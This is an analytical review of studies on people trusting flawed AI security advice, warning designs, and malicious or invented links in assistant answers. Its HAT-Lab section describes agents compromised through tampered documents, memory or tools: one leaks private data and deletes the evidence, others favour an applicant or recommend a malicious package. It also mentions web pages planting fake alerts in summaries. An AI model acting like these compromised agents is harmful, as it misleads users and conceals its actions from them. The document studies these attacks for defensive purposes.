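Lit and colleagues counted five participants who rated the chatbot untrustworthy and did not follow its advice, and four who gave it very low ratings but completed the task anyway. Comments from people who followed advice they doubted show that they did so for several reasons.

The clearest case is a participant the paper calls P2, who reported following the chatbot's firewall instructions from lack of experience, with "little confidence in their correctness". P2 was sceptical throughout, but had no alternative to the chatbot's instructions on the firewall task. When the sound version of the chatbot suggested letting the screen stay unlocked for up to 45 minutes, P2 found this absurd and ignored it. P2 also largely disregarded the bad antivirus advice, which conflicted with what they had learned before and came with products they considered disreputable.

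When the chatbot told P5 to weaken the screen lock, P5 asked why, got no good reasons and gave the chatbot the lowest rating. On the next task, P5 asked several times how to make a secure password, and each time the chatbot suggested something like a word with a special meaning. P5 said they didn't know if they could trust it, then combined the name of someone they knew with their pet's name. The lack of a good reason lowered P5's trust, but P5 still chose a weak password.

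Two other participants were unsure but left their drives unencrypted. P7 doubted the chatbot's explanation but went along with it, and had stopped "blindly following" the chatbot by the screen lock task. P12 received contradictory answers and felt confused. Leaving a drive unencrypted requires no action, so the computer ends up the same whether someone follows the advice or gives up, as P12 did.

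P11 said they disliked and distrusted AI, and gave the firewall advice the lowest rating. The paper states in one place that P11 therefore did not complete the task, but in two others that P11 followed the bad advice and opened ports 20 and 21. P11 asked the chatbot only one question about the firewall and left no explanation, so this case is weak evidence.

P15 thought the encryption advice was wrong and steered the chatbot towards the right answer, but still gave it a middling trust rating of 3, explaining, "I trust it because I was told to use it". Being told to use a chatbot is a good reason to use it but little reason to believe it, which suggests that some trust ratings partly reflected participants doing what the study asked.

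Participants may have followed advice they distrusted even more often than the count suggests. The researchers treated a rating of 1 or 2 as distrust and a rating of 4 or 5 as trust. For a rating of 3, they considered the person's comments, chat logs and actions. P7 gave a 3, voiced doubts and left the drive unencrypted, and the researchers counted this as trust because the logs showed P7 following the advice. This rule can count doubtful people as trusting because they followed the advice. Conversely, P3 knew that the antivirus advice was wrong and ignored it, but still gave the chatbot a 3, apparently because it answered questions about individual products well.

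A study by Liu and colleagues, covered in Blanchard and colleagues' review, offers some support from a larger group. Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers while 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Accepting misinformation despite hesitation was one of the habits that distinguished the people who over-relied most on the chatbot.

### How much the task demanded

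All five task descriptions told participants to ask the chatbot and described the finished result as based on its advice, so a participant who ignored the chatbot could reasonably wonder whether they had done the task at all. The general instructions gave participants some latitude by letting them judge for themselves when a task was complete, with the example of someone who is asked to make the desktop orange and makes it green instead. But a participant who wanted to do the task properly still had good reason to follow advice they doubted.

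In the firewall task, participants faced this pressure even when the advice was sound. The chatbot correctly said that the default settings were fine and that little needed doing. But the task required a firewall that was "setup, configured, and running", which made advice to leave the settings alone sound like a failure to answer. One participant found the answer unhelpful because it did not explain how to set the firewall up. Others pressed for specific rules, received examples and created rules that made the computer less secure. Only four of the eight participants who received sound firewall advice said that they had completed the task.

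Participants also had no internet access, so they could not search for "ports 20 and 21" or read Microsoft's own guidance. They could check the advice only by asking the same chatbot again, as P5 did. One participant said afterwards that they would have wanted more sources before tackling something as unfamiliar as encryption. The experiment therefore probably overstates how often people would follow the same advice in their normal work, where they could look it up.

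Because the bad advice always came last, participants had three tasks to learn that the chatbot was useful, and by the fourth they may also have been tired. Lit and colleagues saw no link between trust and task order during the bad-advice stage, but they had no group that received bad advice from the start or sound advice to the end, so they can't separate the effect of bad advice from the effect of being nearly finished. The advice in the first three tasks wasn't always sound either. The chatbot sometimes suggested long screen-lock delays, and five of the eight people who rated it on that task distrusted it. Participants also never learned between tasks whether the advice had been right.

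A power outage and faults in the virtual machine destroyed the action logs of P2, P3 and P9, and P10's log is incomplete. The researchers kept these participants because their comments and questionnaires seemed clear enough. That is reasonable for P3, who described refusing the advice. It is more of a problem for P2, the best example of following the advice despite distrust, because the evidence that P2 changed the firewall is P2's own account.

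Lit and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt obliged to finish the tasks, but argue that an employee with a company chatbot is in much the same position. This is a fair point, because employers do tell staff to use particular tools, and staff do need to get their laptops working quickly. But if people follow bad advice because they were told to use the chatbot, a company could reduce the danger without changing what anyone believes about AI. It could change the instruction, for example by naming someone to ring when the advice seems wrong.

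There is little evidence from everyday life to compare with the experiment. AlgorithmWatch's *AI probably does lead to more computer security disasters* found no study of how language models affect the security habits of people who do not program, and asked computer repair shops instead. Shops in Bonn and Schweinfurt had not seen a customer who had followed a chatbot's incorrect instructions, but a data recovery specialist in Munich knew the problem well.

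### Whether the organisation's name matters

In the experiment's story, the chatbot was provided by the participant's employer. The employer's authority may have made people more willing to follow the chatbot's instructions, but the experiment cannot show this because everyone saw the same chatbot with the same story. Participants' comments were mixed. One thought the extra firewall rules were "good for companies". P2 would have encrypted the drive only if the employer had directly instructed it, and did not expect a chatbot to represent the employer's policies accurately.

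Blanchard and colleagues set out to review what happens when organisation-backed advisors invent facts. They define these advisors as systems that an organisation offers through its own channels, or that users reasonably take to be providing information on its behalf. Most of the studies they reviewed come from neighbouring settings such as AI search, quizzes and simulated advice. The results differ depending on whether researchers measured scepticism, verification or reliance. One experiment lowered people's general trust in AI as a source without reducing the influence of specific AI-generated misinformation. People became better at detecting errors when they had a description of where the AI tended to fail. Members of the public who used a language model to assess medical symptoms did no better than those using their ordinary resources, although the models did well alone. None of these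 results isolates the effect of an organisation's name, and Blanchard and colleagues describe the influence of a branded interface as understudied.

Relying on a company's own chatbot can be sensible because customers who do so may have some protection that customers who rely on a general one lack. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the site. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. Employees can be in a different position. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten people at a technology company that has more than 300,000 staff and its own AI search tool for personnel matters such as pay and leave. One of the tool's managers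 said that they always tell users "the risk is on you".

Another interviewee at that company thought that people "innately trust things internally" and trusted AI too much. This is one employee's opinion of colleagues, and the accompanying survey had only 25 respondents, who rated their trust in the AI tool at an average of 3.92 out of 5, against 3.72 for the older search system. Both systems belonged to the company, so the company's name can't explain the difference. For important questions, interviewees compared the AI's answer with the old system or asked a colleague, a manager or the personnel department, which the laptop experiment prevented its participants from doing. The manager who spoke of risk said they would not sell their house because of an AI answer.

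The idea that a familiar name builds trust is older than current chatbots. *User Experience of COVID-19 Chatbots*, a 2022 review, describes a study in which people were suspicious of a tool that did not clearly carry their hospital's branding. Their suspicion makes sense because an unbranded page asking about symptoms could belong to anyone. The study shows that a missing name can put people off, but not that a familiar name makes them accept bad advice.

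*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) compared a German university's own chatbot with ChatGPT. Both used the same underlying model by default, but the university's version had the university's logo and colours. Among 116 people who regularly used both, average trust was 3.60 out of 5 for the university's chatbot and 3.08 for ChatGPT. These users also reported noticing fewer invented facts in the university's version. However, on a test of 50 questions, the university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are no evidence that greater accuracy justified the extra trust in the university's chatbot.

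It is less clear that the university's name caused the difference. The university's chatbot also kept conversations out of model training, which is a good reason to prefer it, and it showed no warning about errors during a chat. If the name had caused the difference, people who trusted the university more should have favoured its chatbot by a wider margin, but they trusted both chatbots more. The trust gap also disappeared when Hannig and colleagues compared people who used only one of the systems. People who used both reported being about equally careful with each, at 4.18 and 4.13 out of 5, although the questions did not measure care very reliably. These findings are based on stated trust and self-reported behaviour, so they can't show whether anyone followed more of the university chatbot's advice.

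Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, measured choices with money at stake. Participants decided how much to invest and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. For any amount invested, one fund paid more whatever the market did, although this was hard to see. Someone investing 100 units each period would have about 89 left after fees with one fund and 91 with the other, before any gains or losses. A chatbot then promoted a randomly chosen fund. For 600 investors the chatbot was simply an AI advisor, and for another 600 it came from their bank.

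| Share choosing the better fund | Neutral chatbot | Bank's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot promoted the better fund | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Chatbot promoted the worse fund | 34.4% | 35.2% |

Without advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the chatbot had a large influence in both directions. The bank's name made no significant difference to that influence. The estimates rule out a very large effect of the name but not a modest one. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the name could have raised or lowered the share choosing the better fund by roughly seven to nine percentage points. The researchers also ran the two versions on different days instead of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed slightly.

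A bigger difficulty is that investors who saw the bank's version also knew that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus depending on which fund they chose, though not which choice would trigger it. Greubel and colleagues had expected this disclosure to make people more suspicious. The bank's name may have made people more willing to follow while the disclosed bonus made them less willing, with no visible change overall. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives this some support, reporting that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to. But Greubel and colleagues cite work by Salvi and colleagues in which telling shoppers that a chatbot was promoting sponsored products did not significantly weaken its influence. It is also easier to ignore the name of an invented bank than that of the employer who pays you and can ask why the laptop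 is not ready.

To separate the effect of an employer's authority from the effect of being told to use the chatbot, researchers could ask every participant to set up a laptop and have the chatbot give them all the same bad advice. Half would see the employer's name on the chatbot and half would see no name. Within each half, some would be told to follow the chatbot's advice, while others would be told only that a chatbot was available. If the name matters, people should follow the named chatbot more often than the unnamed one, even when nobody has told them to use it.

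## Warnings shown beside an AI agent's work

A company that can't guarantee its assistant's advice can at least put a warning next to it. A warning matters more when the assistant is an agent, because the agent carries out the task itself and the user often sees only the result. For example, someone who asks an agent to pick the best job applications does so to avoid reading them all.

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people working with agents that the researchers had secretly tampered with. For the study, they built HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform with a working email inbox, PDF résumés, a code repository and other materials typical of such work.

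### Three tasks and three warnings

Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job applicant, writing a medical report from a patient's questionnaire, planning a trip or replying to email. In every task, the researchers had tampered with the documents the agent read, its memory or one of its tools. This made the agent do something the user would not have wanted, such as favouring one applicant, exaggerating a patient's depression score or copying private health details into a flight booking. The tampering worked in 98.9% of trial runs with GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, so nearly every participant should have met a real problem in each task.

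Each participant saw one of three warnings. The static disclaimer appeared once, at the start, like a cookie notice. The reminder was a small icon and a line of text beside every reply from the agent. The interruptive warning was a dialogue box that opened when the agent produced suspicious output. The box stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

For each task, Li and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. They then asked for a description to see who had correctly identified the problem.

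Nine in ten participants had a degree, 39% worked in IT or other technical jobs, and about half used language models every day. Before the tasks, 76% said they often checked what AI systems gave them.

### How much people noticed

Participants noticed something odd 8.6% of the time with the static disclaimer, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the interruptive warning. They correctly identified the problem 2.7% of the time with the static disclaimer and 17.2% with the interruptive warning.

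Li and colleagues present these figures as percentages of users, but they only fit as percentages of tasks. The 183 people who saw the static disclaimer did three tasks each, and 8.6% matches 47 of those 549 tasks but no whole number of the 183 people. The other two figures fit 36 and 45 tasks out of 180. Li and colleagues also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having noticed an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. Participants missed most of the tampering, but the 8.6% figure does not mean that more than nine in ten people who saw the static disclaimer noticed nothing all session.

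The static disclaimer did badly partly because only about a quarter of participants noticed it. One who missed the warnings said they had been "more focused on solving problems", the task the researchers had set. Others checked the agent's work, but only briefly. One student found that the first few results matched and trusted the agent from then on.

Li and colleagues' data support the conclusion that a warning people keep seeing works better than one they see once, but not their stronger conclusion that a warning must interrupt. The gap between the reminder and the interruptive warning is only nine tasks out of 180, and a standard calculation puts the true difference between about −4 and +14 percentage points. The interruptive warning also had the advantage of opening when something was wrong, whereas the reminder appeared beside good and bad replies alike. The experiment did not test a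 quiet note shown only beside suspicious output, which might have worked just as well.

The 25% also looks low given the timing. The system was designed to stop participants and point to a problem, yet they reported nothing odd in three-quarters of the tasks in this group. Some may have found nothing wrong with the output and reasonably answered "no", since the question was about the output, not the box. Others may have dismissed the box as quickly as people dismiss familiar browser warnings.

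### When there is something to check

The interruptive warning helped far more in some tasks than in others. The table shows the percentage of participants who noticed something odd in four of the tasks.

| Task | What the tampered agent did | Static disclaimer | Interruptive warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | Inserted an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
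| Email | Sent out private information and deleted the evidence | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | Overstated a competitor's price | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by how much effort checking took. Participants could check the search answer by trying one of its citations, and they could spot the strange word in the cover letter by rereading it. The false price looked like any other price, and catching it meant finding the real one somewhere else. In the email task, the agent had removed the messages that would have revealed what it had done, so a careful person could read everything left in the inbox and find nothing wrong. A useful warning there would probably have to show the message that the agent had sent.

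This explanation is plausible, and it fits the phishing-link experiment by Lain and colleagues, in which effort alone helped less than working out where a link led. The difference also can't be due to more careful people having been given the search task, because the search and email tasks belonged to the same set of three and the same people did both.

Only about 20 people did each task with the interruptive warning, though, so 50% means about ten people and 15% means three. Li and colleagues also did not measure how long a check took or vary its difficulty within a task. After seeing the results, they judged which tasks were easy to check. The tasks also differ in other ways. People may have known to look for a made-up citation, for instance, because it is a familiar fault of language models.

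### Warnings that made people more trusting

At the end of the study, participants said whether their trust in AI systems had changed. Among those who had missed the tampering, people who had seen the reminder or the interruptive warning often reported a larger rise in trust than people who had seen only the static disclaimer. One IT professional who had missed the tampering said the alert made them more aware of threats and "improved my overall sense of safety".

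Trusting a system more because it has an alarm can be reasonable, since a car with a working brake light is safer than one without. But an alarm only protects people who then find the fault, and these participants seem to have taken the warning as evidence that someone was dealing with the danger.

Pleasantness ratings show a similar pattern. Participants who missed the tampering gave an average of 4.12 out of 5 with the static disclaimer, 4.30 with the reminder and 4.59 with the interruptive warning. Those who noticed it averaged between 3.86 and 3.96. Li and colleagues take the high ratings as a sign that users value being interrupted. However, the highest ratings came from people the interruption had failed to help, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction could easily misjudge how well its warnings work.

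It is less certain that the warnings caused the extra trust. More noticeable warnings led more people to spot a problem, so the people who still missed everything may have been unusually trusting from the start. Comparing only those people therefore mixes the effect of the warning with differences in who missed the problem. A fairer test would compare the average change in trust across everyone who saw each warning, whether or not they noticed anything.

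*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers weak evidence that a warning can increase users' confidence in an AI. In a survey, 52 people rated short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI. Some took a notice that AI information might be inaccurate as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar does not report how many felt this way. The survey also shows how little people can tell researchers about what influenced them. Participants rated the disclaimer's effect on their opinion at an average of 3.40 out of 5 when it appeared in bold below the passage, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

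### Whether experts did worse

Technical professionals noticed less than other participants under all three warnings.

| | Static disclaimer | Reminder | Interruptive warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical professionals | 6.8% | 18.4% | 22.2% |
| Other participants | 9.6% | 21.5% | 26.5% |

Technical professionals also noticed problems less often than other participants in the two programming tasks, where their expertise ought to have helped most. When the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed anything odd, compared with 8.1% of the others. When it misjudged the quality of a candidate's code, 9.1% of technical professionals noticed, compared with 13.5% of the others.

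Li and colleagues call this the expert's paradox. They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output but don't question how the agent produced it. One participant trusted the AI with the logic and said, "I just check for simple syntax errors". Someone who checks only for those would catch a missing bracket but not a well-written recommendation to install the wrong package.

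The data are only weak evidence that the paradox exists, though the explanation may be right. Li and colleagues report no significance test for the gap. In a standard test based on their counts, with the three warnings kept separate, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. In the programming tasks, 8.1% and 13.5% would correspond to three and five people out of 37.

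The two groups also did different mixes of tasks. The researchers gave the set with the medical and programming tasks to people with relevant backgrounds. Tampering was harder to spot in some tasks than in others, so part of the overall gap could come from the difference in tasks. The comparison is fairer within the programming tasks, but the "other participants" there may also have been able programmers, because the researchers strongly recommended those tasks for people with technical jobs or more than three years of coding.

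A safer reading is that technical expertise gave no visible protection, which matters to companies that assume their IT staff can supervise agents without further help. Education gave no visible protection either. In the analysis of personal characteristics, people with a master's degree or doctorate noticed problems 4.6% of the time, compared with 10.7% for everyone else, a statistically significant difference.

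Participants who were confident in their ability to spot AI errors noticed problems 8.0% of the time, about as often as less confident participants (8.9%). Past experience was slightly more predictive. Of those who noticed an attack, 81% had previously encountered or heard of problems with AI, compared with 65% of those who did not notice one. Participants who rated the agent's output low for trustworthiness noticed problems more than three times as often as those who rated it high. But they gave these ratings after the task, so some of them probably distrusted the output because they had noticed a problem.

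### Missing comparisons

HAT-Lab had no group without a warning, so it can't show whether the static disclaimer helped. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice the disclaimer, so results for the group given it may be close to what people would do with no warning. This is an assumption, and it makes the static disclaimer a baseline rather than something the experiment tested.

The agent had also been tampered with in every task, so a participant who answered "yes" or "unsure" was always right. A warning that made people vaguely suspicious of everything would have scored well. The figures for correctly identifying the problem are somewhat reassuring, because vague suspicion doesn't produce an accurate description. But those figures depend on how much the dialogue box revealed, since participants could have repeated what they had just read in it.

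The bigger limitation is that the main results come from questionnaires. Although HAT-Lab recorded what participants did on screen, these results don't show how many submitted the altered letter, chose the favoured applicant or accepted the malicious package. Participants could have noticed a problem and acted anyway. Some people who set up a laptop with help from a misleading chatbot followed advice they already doubted. A hiring manager might also reject the agent's candidate for ordinary reasons without suspecting tampering.

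The questionnaire may also have affected the results. For the cover-letter task, it asked whether participants had noticed anything odd, then told them that one letter contained manipulated content and asked how serious that was. Anyone who answered this before the questions about another task had a strong hint about the study's purpose, which could have made them more watchful or just more willing to answer "unsure". The order of the questions also weakens the claim by Li and colleagues that users recognise risky tasks but fail to act on that knowledge. Participants rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, yet caught only 7.3% of the attacks in it. But if the other questionnaires followed the same pattern, participants gave that rating after learning what had gone wrong.

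Finally, the group sizes don't match. The methods describe random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but the results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and the paper doesn't explain the change. This would matter a great deal if the researchers had moved people into the static-disclaimer group afterwards, for example because a warning had failed to appear. In the most extreme case, all 82 extra people in that group came from the other two and noticed nothing. The rates for the original groups would then be 15.5%, 11.7% and 15.2%, and the advantage of the more noticeable warnings would disappear. That extreme is unlikely, but without an explanation, the comparison between warnings deserves less confidence than a randomised experiment of this size normally would.

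### General notices that a model may be wrong

Experiments with ordinary chatbots are less realistic than HAT-Lab but include some comparisons it lacks. For *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people 18 questions with answers by GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained a subtle made-up detail and six a glaring one. For one question, the true answer was "white", the subtle version gave a pale violet and the glaring version gave neon green. For half the participants, every answer came with a notice that it might contain inaccurate information.

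The notice made people slightly better at telling true answers from false ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, it lowered the average rating of obvious fabrications from 2.56 to 2.30 and of subtle ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Ratings of true answers stayed at about 4.0, so the notice improved people's judgment rather than just making them more cautious. The share of subtle fabrications that people marked as inaccurate rose from 25% to 32%, which means that people who saw the notice still failed to reject about two-thirds of them.

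Nahar and colleagues also gave participants buttons to like, dislike or share each answer. The notice changed what people believed, and those who saw it disliked more of the invented answers, but they liked and shared those answers about as often as participants who didn't see it. Pressing the buttons had no consequences, so this is weak evidence about real sharing.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured reliance more directly. Its 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers, with a small bonus for being right. For some, the advice ended with a sentence reminding them to verify it.

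On the logic questions, the disclaimer reduced the share of people who adopted wrong advice from 56% to 44%. The share who adopted correct advice rose from 66% to 71%, which could be chance, but the ratio between the two kinds of reliance improved significantly. On the jar estimates, the disclaimer did not significantly improve that ratio. Depending on how strictly Bo and colleagues defined reliance, people with the disclaimer either behaved much as before or followed both good and bad estimates somewhat less.

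The disclaimer's success with logic questions is encouraging, but it only just reached statistical significance, in a study that made dozens of such comparisons. It's also odd that the disclaimer worked, because it told people to verify the advice after the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. All they could do was think again. That may be enough for a logic puzzle, which contains everything needed to solve it, but not for estimating how many chickpeas are in a jar. Each person saw only four pieces of advice, and Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the disclaimer.

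Newer work is less encouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, report a randomised trial of the notice that ChatGPT users see every day. According to a review by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the notice while working on diagnoses took the chatbot's advice about as readily as students who did not. This may be because the students already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes. From the studies they reviewed, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

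The modest benefits of warnings may be even smaller in everyday use. Two-thirds of the answers in Nahar and colleagues' experiment were invented, and about half the advice in Bo and colleagues' was bad, so participants were often right to be suspicious. If an assistant is wrong once in fifty answers, its user sees the same notice on the other forty-nine and soon learns that it rarely accompanies an error.

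A disclaimer may be more effective if it gives people a clear next step, such as calling a doctor, than if it only tells them to be careful. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, which examines the cautions that models attach to medical answers, describes the evidence on their effectiveness as inconclusive. But it cites one study in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional.

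### When the assistant warns of a scam

When Li and colleagues asked participants what protection they wanted from agents, the most popular choice was a real-time warning about risky output, such as a suspicious link. In all the experiments above, the warning was about the AI's own work. An assistant can also warn a user about a message from someone else, for example when the user pastes in an email and asks whether it is genuine.

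Language models can detect the signs of phishing that a warning needs to point out. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a fake Facebook notification about a login from a new device, with a button to report the intruder. All the models in the study identified suspicious features in the email. Llama 3.1, for example, flagged the sender's address, which had nothing to do with Facebook, and the buttons, which led to a harmful link. A user who received that analysis would have to choose between two security warnings, because the scam email also posed as one and offered a quick way to feel safe.

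It is much harder to establish how many users would heed the assistant. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on phishing written by language models, notes that user studies often stop once participants have judged whether a message is phishing, credible or written by AI. Those judgments don't show whether people avoid doing what the attacker wants. Figures for how often people act on an assistant's own scam warning are difficult to find. The rates from HAT-Lab are a poor substitute because its participants were busy with something else, whereas a person who asks whether an email is a scam is already suspicious and has invited the warning. For that reason alone, people who ask would probably heed the warning more often than HAT-Lab's participants did.

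Unrequested warnings are more worrying than requested ones, because someone whose assistant flags scams every week may assume an unflagged email is safe. False alarms can also do harm, for example if the assistant flags a real message from the bank and the user ignores it.

An assistant that screens email has to read the messages it judges, so an attacker can write a message aimed at the assistant. In HAT-Lab's email task, one hostile message was enough to make the agent send out private information and hide what it had done. An agent compromised this way might not warn the user at all, and a user who relied on its warnings would have little reason to check.

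## Wrong and harmful links in real assistants

An assistant that nobody has tampered with can still send someone to a bad address. It may make the address up, or find a scammer's page while searching the web and mistake it for the real one. How much it makes sense to check links depends on how often this happens, and the most widely reported figures come from companies that sell protection against bad links.

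### Login pages

Netcraft sells services that detect phishing sites and get them taken down. For its report *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (2025), researchers asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions used everyday wording, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. The models returned 131 different hostnames, 34% of which the brands did not control.

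The breakdown shows that the 34% is a share of the 97 domains behind those hostnames, not of the hostnames themselves. A hostname is a full server name, such as login.example.com, and its domain is the registered part, example.com. The right brand owned 64 of the domains. Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, were parked (registered but not in real use) or had no active content. The remaining five (5%) belonged to unrelated but legitimate businesses.

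Neither figure measures how often users are harmed. Someone who opens one of the 28 inactive addresses gets an error or a placeholder page and loses a few seconds. The address becomes dangerous only if a criminal takes it over and puts a fake login page there, and the model keeps suggesting it. Someone who lands on an unrelated company's website will probably notice, and that company isn't trying to steal passwords. None of the 97 domains was in a category for live phishing sites.

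The 34% is a share of the different domains the models gave, not of their answers, because the researchers counted each domain once, however often it came up. If a model answered the same question ten times, giving a bank's real address eight times and two different wrong addresses once each, two-thirds of the domains would be wrong but only a fifth of the answers. Netcraft treated the 34% as a rate of wrong answers when it said that over a third of users might end up on a website belonging to someone else.

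Netcraft's next test, reported in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, came closer to measuring danger because it counted links to live sites that attackers controlled. In June 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retailers. Of the 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained at least one such link. Answers had about seven links on average, so the share of all links that were malicious was lower, at 0.28% of 20,706.

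The two tests counted different things, so the fall from 34% to 1.7% does not show that assistants became safer. The earlier models also answered without browsing the web, while the later assistants searched it and sometimes picked up a scammer's page. In one answer, Copilot's first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. A user who always opens the first link could face more or less danger than the 0.28% figure suggests, depending on where the bad links tend to appear. Netcraft gives no figures on their order.

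### Shops

In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, tested AI assistants with shopping questions. It collected 6,795 answers about 151 brands in two rounds, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). The questions included whether a brand ships internationally and what its regional websites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*).

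Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Of the answers that showed one, 57% (about 5% of all answers) recommended it as a place to buy, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it.

ChatGPT gave most of the warnings, and warned shoppers in 24% of its answers that showed a risky shop. If each assistant supplied a third of these answers, Perplexity and Gemini together warned shoppers in about 3% of theirs. Their users would have had little reason to assume a shop was safe because no warning appeared.

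Podqi defined risk broadly, including shops that impersonated a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned domains that a scammer might later take over. These differ in severity, since a shopper who pays an impostor may receive nothing, while one who buys a counterfeit still receives a bag. The headline percentages also include answers that warned against the shop. Podqi sells brand protection and so benefits from a high count, but that doesn't mean the count is wrong.

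The rate depended heavily on the question. Questions about international delivery and regional websites produced risky addresses in 16% of answers, sometimes because the assistant invented a regional shop for a brand that had none. The rate for well-known brands was about half that for smaller ones. The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, so even a figure from the same month can be out of date.

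According to Antipov, Google and OpenAI responded that they were continuing to improve accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity cited its strong results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

| Test | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | Domains the brand did not control | 34% of distinct domains |
| Netcraft, June 2026 | Live malicious links | 1.7% of answers, 0.28% of links |
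| Podqi, September 2026 | Risky shops, including counterfeit sellers and abandoned domains | 9% of answers |

### How far the tests reach

Most conversations with an assistant are not about login pages or shops. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied conversations that 310 ChatGPT users had donated. ChatGPT searched the web in 42,273 of 690,754 exchanges, or about 6%. The share was rising, but multiplying Podqi's 9% by all the questions people ask ChatGPT would still greatly overestimate the number of risky links.

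*The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found an even higher figure, with 47% of responses from seven AI search tools judged risky. But the researchers started with 100 known malicious websites and built their queries from words on those sites. This method tests whether a tool filters out bad pages that match a query, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users meet them. ChatGPT's search cited a malicious site without a warning for 12 of the 100 keyword queries, but for only 5 when the researchers rephrased the same keywords as ordinary questions.

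Judging assistants fairly also requires comparing them with what people would otherwise use. A later version of the same study, *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, found that AI search tools were safer than traditional search engines. Netcraft's tests didn't include a traditional search engine, so they can't show whether someone looking for a bank's login page would be safer using one instead of an assistant.

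Many bad links are merely useless. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), ten models answered research questions with links to their sources. Depending on the model, 3.0% to 13.3% of the links were invented and 5.4% to 18.5% did not open. A dead link wastes a few seconds for anyone who clicks it, and it may make the answer look better supported to someone who doesn't.

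None of these tests covers a page that the user chose. A disclosure in May 2026 showed that a web page could place false alerts and links inside ChatGPT's summary of it. A user who had asked only for a summary could then see what looked like a security notice from ChatGPT, much like the expired-certificate message that an employee might get from a company's assistant. The user could not tell whether the alert was genuine just by checking that the page was on the right website. The disclosure did not show how often this happens.

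### People who lost money

In the clearest case of harm, a developer lost about $2,500 in November 2024 after using code that ChatGPT's search had generated, according to Luo and colleagues, who cite an online thread about the incident. The code directed him to a fake service for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and he sent it his private key, the secret that controls his funds. Thieves took his assets within 30 minutes. Unlike the tests, this case includes the assistant's message, the user's action and the loss.

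Netcraft describes a campaign, possibly the same one, that promoted a fake Solana service to developers and AI coding assistants. The company found at least five people who had followed the harmful instructions and copied the malicious code into their own public projects. Only some of the projects showed signs of AI coding tools, so an assistant may not have been responsible in every case. Netcraft doesn't establish how much money any of these people lost.

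Shoppers have lost money to the kind of site that Podqi counted. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT's shopping results included copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. TechSpot reports that the fake shops took orders, delivered nothing and stole payment details. A ChatGPT spokesperson said the company had removed the sites from its search index. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* also links ChatGPT's shopping results to fraud against users, but names no victim, so it's hard to tell how many buyers reached the fake shops through ChatGPT rather than through an advertisement or an ordinary search.

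A journalist wrote in Tom's Guide about shopping with ChatGPT and being cheated when buying a bathing suit. Here too, it is unclear whether ChatGPT supplied the link. Incidents like these show that the danger is real, but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the people who followed an assistant's links without trouble, and some victims may never realise which link caused the loss.

### When a check is worth the time

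Security advice usually tells people to check every link. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that users who ignore such advice are often being reasonable. Everyone who follows the advice pays for it in time, every day, but it helps only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Experts tend to recommend anything that reduces the risk at all. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a stricter test, in which advice is worthwhile only if

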